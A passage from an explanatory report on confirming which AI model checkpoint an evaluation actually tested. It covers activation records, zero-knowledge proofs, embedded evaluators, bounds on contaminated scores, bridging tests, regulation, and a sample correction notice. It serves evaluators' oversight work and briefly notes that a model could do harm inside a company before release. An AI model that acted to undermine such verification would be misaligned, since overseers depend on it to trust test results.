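A provider without suitable hardware can record part of the computation instead. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce the next token, and they depend on the weights and all the text so far. A verifier who has the weights can run a question and its answer through the model, recompute the activations and compare them with the record. This is faster than generating the answer because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together.

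Storing every activation would take too much space. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token, so 32 tokens take up 262,144 bytes at two bytes per number. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest of these activations and encodes their positions and values in a polynomial. The polynomial's 128 two-byte coefficients and two bytes of supporting data total 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the original size. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own run and checks whether the polynomial gives nearly the same values at those positions. Large activations work well for this because rounding changes them relatively little.

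DiFR, the replay method described earlier, has a version that uses activations. It multiplies the activations by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distance between two sets of activations. The verifier then needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, compared with about 300 when it sees only the text.

These records can reveal a changed system prompt as well as a changed model, since both alter the activations. But they require the provider to modify its serving software, and the verifier has to allow for rounding differences between machines. The verifier also needs the weights, so for a closed model the check must happen inside the company or at a third party it trusts.

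The activations show which model processed the text, but a different model may have written it. Some servers save time by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If a bug made the server accept every drafted token, the large model's activations could still look correct. The verifier therefore also has to check whether the large model would have chosen those tokens.

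### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the evaluator can check the computation without seeing the weights or repeating it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the evaluator's input.

Proof systems rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. For example, suppose someone claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. Instead of multiplying them again, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

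C × r = A × (B × r)

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Cr and A(Br) both equal (63, 143). If the last entry of C were 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. Proof systems for language models combine many random checks, more complicated than this one, with cryptography that hides the weights.

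Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites an earlier figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core. It also reports that the company Attestable announced a faster system in August 2026. That system was limited to 16,000 tokens and used whole-number arithmetic for the matrix multiplications. Attestable calls both restrictions temporary, but for now the token limit could cut off long answers, and the whole-number arithmetic is a form of quantization.

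In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs:

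| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 card with 24 processor cores |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times per card, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

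A 72-fold overhead rules this out for a busy commercial service, but it is manageable for something as small as an evaluation. For 200 requests of 1,024 tokens each, one card would need about 31 minutes to produce the proofs, plus the 39 minutes for the commitment. The evaluator would download 3.8 GB and spend just under an hour checking it. If each answer were 32,000 tokens long, the limit in Corvid 3's specification, the proofs would take at least 16 hours on one card, assuming the speed didn't fall on longer texts.

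FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written for the proof assistant Lean. The team used Lean to prove that the slow verifier accepts only statements that its security theorem covers, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A bug in the program that produces the proofs is less worrying for an evaluator, because a sound verifier would reject a false proof.

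Like attestation, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't show whether the provider chose the right checkpoint. If the provider commits to the wrong one, it will correctly prove that the wrong checkpoint produced every answer.

### People inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company but is employed by an outside organization. The evaluator can ask the training team which checkpoint the company plans to release and check the answer against the training record. This is the best protection against a wrong expected value. But a person is unlikely to notice that a gateway diverted 20 of 200 questions without reading the logs.

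| Mistake | Attestation | Activation record | Zero-knowledge proof | People inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server loads the wrong checkpoint | Found | Found, if the verifier has the right weights | Found | Found if somebody checks |
| A gateway sends one question in ten elsewhere | Found if every answer is signed | Found on the answers checked | Found if every answer has a proof | Easily missed |
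| The provider adds a system prompt | Found if the signature covers the full input | Found | Found if the proof covers the full input | Found if somebody reads the configuration |
| The expected hash belongs to the wrong checkpoint | Missed | Missed | Missed | Can be found |

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that also tested o1, what Anthropic calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

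OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with pilot projects for four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms and welcomes the program, but says it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Their published terms differ in how much they help an evaluator to confirm which checkpoint is under test.

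| Evaluator | Published access | Can it confirm the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access with internal tools | Probably, if ordinary staff can look it up |
| METR at OpenAI | Answers from relevant checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with records of the run | Partly, by comparing checkpoints and records |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, and researchers to question | Partly, by comparing checkpoints and records |
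| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the models' internals | Possibly, by comparing activations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Not without OpenAI's help |

Access to a checkpoint doesn't by itself confirm its identity. An evaluator who selects "step-190000" from an internal menu still has to trust that it was labelled correctly. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes give METR and Apollo Research access to checkpoints but don't mention hashing the files or inspecting the machine that serves them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists no such right either, although Transluce's staff can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. Even employee-like access may not include the weight files, since AI companies often limit which of their own staff can access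 them.

Checkpoint labels matter more now that outsiders test models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some risks, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. A team that follows a model through training may handle dozens of checkpoints and could confuse two of them at any transfer.

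Restrictions on whom assessors can talk to make such mistakes harder to discover. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer who notices that a server has loaded the wrong checkpoint may well mention it there first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

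An assessor who learns of a mix-up may not be free to publish it. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", which here means the company's own confirmation, not a hardware signature. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

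METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That reason wouldn't apply to a weight file's hash, which reveals nothing about how the model works. Embedded evaluators could therefore ask for permission to hash the weights on the serving machine before and after a test, and to publish the result with their findings.

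## Correcting and reporting a result from the wrong system

An evaluator who discovers that another system answered part of a test should immediately stop using the score and warn anyone who is about to rely on it, even before knowing the cause. Before fixing the endpoint or rerunning the test, the evaluator should copy the raw requests and replies, the harness log, the cache and the server's configuration, and ask the provider to keep its routing records for the run. Restarting a server can erase its startup log, and emptying a cache destroys the stored answers that might explain the error.

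### Finding what the error affected

If each reply names the model that wrote it, the evaluator can list the affected answers. Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate the affected period from the times of the regular checks. Suppose hourly checks passed until 14:00, failed at 15:00 and passed again at 18:00 after a repair. Every answer between 14:00 and 18:00 is suspect. Earlier answers may also have come from the wrong model, because a check with 50% power misses a substitute half the time and could easily have done so at both 13:00 and 14:00. If the check's errors are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is only about 3% (0.5⁵), so it is reasonable to treat everything since 10:00 as suspect.

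The same fault may have affected other runs that used the same endpoint, cache or harness version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run. Those labels speed up the search for affected runs. For example, a search for stubs can skip debugging runs, where a stub does no harm.

The evaluator also needs a list of the decisions, papers and leaderboards that used the score. A decision is safe if every score consistent with the remaining evidence would have led to the same decision.

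If the wrong model graded the answers, the evaluator can keep them and grade them again, but if the wrong model wrote them, the evaluator needs new answers from the right one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, recommends publishing a card for each task that lists, among other things, which analyses need only re-scoring and which need the model to answer again.

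| What the evaluator finds | What to do with the result |
|---|---|
| The right model answered, but the wrong model graded | Grade the saved answers again |
| Another system gave certain answers, and the intended system is still available | Rerun all of those questions |
| Another system gave certain answers, and the intended system is gone | Publish a range instead of a single score |
| A known wrong checkpoint answered everything | Withdraw the score and republish it under that checkpoint's name |
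| Nobody can tell what answered | Withdraw the score |

A partial rerun has to include every affected question, whatever its first score. Suppose a model gets each question right 70% of the time. If the evaluator reruns only the questions the model failed, the expected score rises to 91% (70% + 30% × 70%) even if nothing was wrong with the first run. Rerunning some unaffected questions also helps check that the endpoint hasn't changed since the original run.

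### Bounding a partly contaminated score

When a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can still work out the highest and lowest scores the intended system could have got. Let f be the share of questions that another system answered, and s the intended system's score on the rest. The intended system has already earned (1 − f)s of the total. On the missing questions it could have got anything from none right to all of them right, so

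(1 − f)s ≤ full score ≤ (1 − f)s + f

With f = 8% and s = 70%, the lower end is 0.92 × 70% = 64.4% and the upper end is 72.4%. The width of the range always equals f.

The intended system's score on the questions it answered is a reasonable estimate of how it would have done on the missing ones only if the questions went missing at random, and safety classifiers don't reroute questions at random. Suppose an outside tester gives Corvid 3, the fictional model from earlier, a test with 1,000 questions, 100 of them about biology. A gateway sends 80 of the biology questions to a smaller model, which gets 24 right. Corvid 3 answers the other 920 and gets 644 (70%) right, including 15 of the 20 biology questions that reached it.

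| | Published score | Possible range for Corvid 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 66.8% | 64.4% to 72.4% |
| The 100 biology questions | 39% | 15% to 95% |

The overall score is still informative, but the biology score is almost useless. If the developer's rule requires extra safeguards at 60% in biology, the model would avoid them with its published 39%, even though its true score could be far above 60%. Corvid 3 scored 75% on the 20 questions it did answer, which is a warning sign, but the classifier may have let through the easy ones.

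Bounds are also less useful for rare events. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the requests it received, and another system answered the other 8% of the test, the model's unsafe rate on the whole test could be anywhere from 1.8% to 9.8%. A small amount of contamination can therefore make a very good safety score unreliable.

If the evaluator knows how many answers came from the substitute but not which ones, the range is twice as wide, because the number of correct answers that came from the substitute is also unknown. The true score can be up to f below or above the published one, which gives a range of 58.8% to 74.8% for the 66.8% in the example. None of these ranges includes ordinary sampling error, which the evaluator should also report.

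### Bridging tests

A developer that tested an earlier checkpoint can use a *bridging test* to support the claim that the result also applies to the released model. The developer draws a random sample of the original questions, gives them to both checkpoints in the same harness, and compares the difference in scores with a margin it fixed beforehand.

The margin should depend on the decision. If the old checkpoint scored 52% and the threshold for extra safeguards is 60%, an increase of 8 points would reach it, so a 5-point margin leaves some room for error in the old score.

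Since both checkpoints answer the same questions, only those that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If the released checkpoint alone is right on a share b of the questions and the old one alone on a share c, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

d = b − c, and d ± 1.96 × √((b + c − d²)/n)

where n is the number of questions. To show that the released checkpoint is not much more capable, the whole interval has to lie below the margin. To show that the two are equivalent, it has to lie between −5 and +5 points.

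| Questions | Only released checkpoint right | Only old checkpoint right | Difference and 95% interval, in points | Statistically significant? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 8 | +6 (−3.1 to +15.1) | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 140 | 80 | +6 (+3.1 to +8.9) | Yes | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 115 | 105 | +1 (−1.9 to +3.9) | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 480 | 400 | +2 (+0.5 to +3.5) | Yes | Yes |

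In the first row, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", although the released checkpoint might be 15 points better. A smaller sample makes that result more likely, since with ten questions almost no difference is significant. At the table's 22% disagreement rate, showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 340 questions, even if the two scores are exactly equal. The last row could mislead a careless reader in the opposite way, because a difference can be real but too small to matter.

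Published guidance on comparing models usually warns against treating a chance difference in scores as real, rather than against concluding that two models are equal. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), explains that a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. But we can't conclude from these scores that the models are equal. If they answered separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +14 points.

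A bridging test covers only the kinds of task in its sample. In the dispute over o1, the reported change was in following instructions, so the sample would have needed agent tasks, because a bridging test that used only multiple-choice questions could have missed the change.

### What standards and laws require

The most specific rule about tested versions is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary standard for what a developer's model report should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. At minimum, the report must state which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the deployed one, and whether the deployed safeguards were active. A developer that tested only versions other than the deployed one gets full credit if it also estimates how their capabilities differ from the deployed model's.

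One suggested way to do this is in effect a bridging test, with both models run on a benchmark hard enough that they don't both score near the maximum. But McCaslin and colleagues also accept a brief qualitative description, because no method is well established. A sentence saying that the later changes were small might be enough, which is a low standard for a claim about dangerous capabilities. Their example of good wording is stricter about names and gives each tested version a timestamp to the second.

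In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released its own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and one of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. The International Network built its guidance on that document and asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the revision of the evaluation code and all relevant settings.

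Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories that develop a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, a comparison of scores across versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could expose a stub that answered every question, but they would probably miss a substitute that answered only 8% of them (the chance of missing it is 0.92⁵ ≈ 66%).

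The EU code also requires a signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. One example in the code is a development suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, which would seem to include learning that a decisive test ran on the wrong checkpoint. The update must include a changelog with the reason, a version number and the date. The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, then normally five business days to give it to the AI Office. The code might not require an update if testing the wrong checkpoint made no difference to the case for accepting the risks.

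The code sets its own conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model's scores on relevant light benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The code gives no numerical margin, so a developer should choose one before seeing the scores.

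Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The underlying law applies to companies whether or not they sign. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that companies may show compliance in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026.

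California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less specific. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but they don't have to say which checkpoint they tested. They must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives them some freedom to treat a late change as minor.

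SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A false statement caused by an honest mix-up would probably fall under that exception at first. A developer that repeated the statement after discovering the error would have a harder time showing that it was reasonable. Testing the wrong checkpoint isn't in itself one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting deadline for those incidents wouldn't apply.

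Neither STREAM's rule on versions nor SB 53's list of contents mentions numerical precision. Tech Policy Press's *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* argues that evaluations should have to name the deployed configuration, including precision, because a developer may test a model at full precision and release a compressed one. In the cases it examines, precision labels understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14, so a file hash or a measured size would be more useful than a label such as "4-bit".

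### Writing the correction

No developer is known to have published a correction because a safety score came from the wrong system. The closest example is the notice Willison quotes about the ignored reasoning setting at Microsoft's Azure. It gives the cause and confirms that a fix had reached all the affected machines the previous afternoon. That is admirably direct, but the quoted notice doesn't give the date the fault began, so a customer with a month of results couldn't tell which ones to discard.

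A notice for the Corvid 3 example could read like this, assuming that the tester managed to rerun the missing questions:

> Correction, December 4, 2026: "Hazardous knowledge in Corvid 3", published November 27, reported that Corvid 3 (snapshot corvid-3-helpful-2026-11-20) correctly answered 66.8% of 1,000 questions, and 39% of the 100 biology questions among them. A smaller model, Corvid 3 Mini, had answered 80 of the biology questions on November 24, between 09:40 and 10:15 UTC, because we left a fallback rule on in our gateway. We found the error on December 1 by comparing the requested and returned model names. We checked all our other runs through this gateway since October 1 and found no more mismatches. On December 2 we reran the 80 questions on the original snapshot with the fallback off, along with 100 unaffected questions as a check, and the returned name was correct for all 180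 answers. Corvid 3 answered 60 of the 80 correctly, so its corrected scores are 70.4% overall and 75% in biology. The biology score is above the developer's 60% line for extra safeguards. We told the developer on December 1 that the earlier score was unreliable, and sent the corrected one on December 3. We have kept the original answers and both run records, and auditors can ask to see them.

The notice gives both the old and new scores, so someone who finds 39% quoted elsewhere can recognize it as the faulty figure. If the tester had not been able to rerun the questions, they would have given the ranges of 64.4% to 72.4% and 15% to 95% in the fourth paragraph, and told the developer in the fifth that the test could no longer support releasing the system without extra safeguards.

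The tester also has to contact the people who copied the score, because a correction on the tester's own website won't change a leaderboard or a paper. Some databases make this easier. Each record in EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public register of evaluation results, has a link for submitting corrections.
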